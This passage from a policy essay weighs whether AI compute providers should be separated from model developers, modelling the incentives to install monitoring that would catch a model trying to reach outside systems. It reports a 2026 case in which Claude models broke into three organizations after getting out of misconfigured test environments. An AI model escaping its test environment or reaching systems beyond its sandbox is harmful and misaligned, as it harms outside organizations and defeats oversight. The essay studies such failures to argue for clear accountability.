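Testing a model for longer, refusing dangerous requests or pausing a training run usually costs money. Like repairs to a reactor's emergency cooling system, these precautions mostly protect the public. AI companies in the United States have no equivalent of the NRC, the regulator that can close a reactor, though Jayapal's framework would create one that shuts down any company that breaks the terms of its charter.

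The long-term contracts that give a separated industry enough capacity can also make it expensive for a developer to pause training. Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Google whether or not it uses the chips. At $27 billion a year, two weeks cost about $1 billion. A pause would not waste all of that, because the company could use many of the chips to serve customers instead, but a developer with fixed commitments still loses more by stopping than one that pays by the hour. Taylor and Wolak saw the same danger for reactors that have sold their output in advance.

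### The two firms again, this time training a model

The example of the power plant and the frozen pipes can be adapted to AI. A provider rents a data center to a developer for a training run. Monitoring the traffic that leaves the building would catch an intruder copying the model or the model trying to reach outside systems, and the provider would have to install it. The following savings are invented figures in millions of dollars, weighted by the chance of an incident. The provider saves b1 = 3, mainly because other customers would leave after a break-in. The developer saves b2 = 8 because it keeps its model secret. The public saves e = 60.

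If the provider owns 14.6% of the developer, which is Amazon's stake in Anthropic, it also gets 14.6% of the developer's saving, so its gain rises from 3 to about 4.2.

| Cost of monitoring | Separate provider (gains 3) | Provider with a 14.6% stake (gains 4.2) | One firm that owns both (gains 11) | Society as a whole (gains 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | does not install | installs | installs | worth doing |
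| 9 | does not install | does not install | installs | worth doing |
| 40 | does not install | does not install | does not install | worth doing |

At a cost of 9, the developer could pay the provider between 6 and 8 to install the system, and both would gain. This bargain should be easier to reach than in electricity because there are only two parties and a developer that pays for protection gets it, whereas a careful Texas retailer could not keep its own customers out of the blackouts. At a cost of 40, only a legal requirement would get the system installed, whoever owns the companies. With these numbers, separation can change the outcome only for costs between 3 and 11, while every structure fails for costs between 11 and 71.

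The example changes if monitoring also delays the model. Suppose the system costs the provider c = 2, but checking its alarms holds up the release and costs the developer d = 15 in lost sales. For a provider that owns a share s of the developer, the net gain is

(b1 − c) + s × (b2 − d)

| Who decides | Calculation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate provider | 3 − 2 | +1 |
| Provider with a 14.6% stake | 1 + 0.146 × (8 − 15) | about 0 |
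| Provider with a 23.6% stake | 1 + 0.236 × (8 − 15) | −0.7 |
| One firm that owns both | 11 − 17 | −6 |
| Society as a whole | 71 − 17 | +54 |

Now the separate provider wants the monitoring and the integrated firm doesn't, because the integrated firm also bears the delay. This reverses the usual result in electricity, where separation could only weaken the reason to install a safeguard. It gives some numerical support for the independence that Heim and colleagues asked for, and is the best safety argument for separating the layers.

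Monitoring works only if all providers follow the same rule, because the developer would be 7 worse off with it and would move to a provider that didn't insist on it. If the law required every provider to install the monitoring system, a separate provider would have its own reason to comply. An integrated firm could save 6 by evading the rule, so inspectors would have to watch it more closely.

A separate provider can also depend too heavily on one customer. Suppose the provider would otherwise gain 1 from insisting on the monitoring, but doing so carries a one-in-five chance of losing a customer worth 10 in profit. The expected loss of 2 leaves the provider 1 worse off. If Microsoft really gets around 70% of its AI revenue from OpenAI, selling any OpenAI shares it owns would not make it an independent inspector.

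### Tests that crossed company boundaries

There is already some evidence on how AI companies share responsibility. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests involving an outside evaluation firm. In such an arrangement, the developer can assume that the tester has sealed off the test environment, while the tester assumes that the developer is watching the model. If neither checks, nobody notices when the model gets out of the test environment.

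These incidents support the view that whenever safety work crosses a company boundary, someone has to be named as responsible for all of it. Separating compute from models would add such a boundary to every large training run. Structural separation did not cause the incidents, however. No law had divided the companies, and a developer hires an outside tester for the same reason that a utility hires contractors. An integrated developer that ran all its own tests could make the same mistake if one department relied on another.

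### A voluntary accord and binding duties

The rules that might settle such questions are mostly new. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, and it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, which listed the signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud companies, did not sign.

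The accord looks much like NERC's voluntary standards before 2005, or the winter advice that Texas plant owners were free to ignore before 2021. An outside auditor is useful because it can at least tell a board what is wrong, but the companies the rule is meant for are the most likely to ignore the auditor.

State and European law goes further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, also under threat of fines. In July 2026 the EU postponed its separate rules for AI used in high-risk settings such as hiring until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law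 Review reported. Cantwell's framework would add federal standards, independent audits before release and access for outside testers, but Congress has not passed it.

These laws are closer to the reliability standards that followed the 2003 blackout, because a developer can be punished for a missing precaution before anyone is hurt. They are weaker in that AI developers largely write the safety plans they are judged by, while NERC's standards set specific requirements, such as the minimum distance between trees and power lines.

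Both laws also place these duties mainly on developers. That makes sense when one company both trains the model and owns the chips, as Google does, because it can't blame anyone else. If Congress separated compute from model development without adding duties for the compute company, that company could rent out a data center for the largest training run in the country with no obligation to monitor the run, report a break-in to the developer's regulator, or stop the run.
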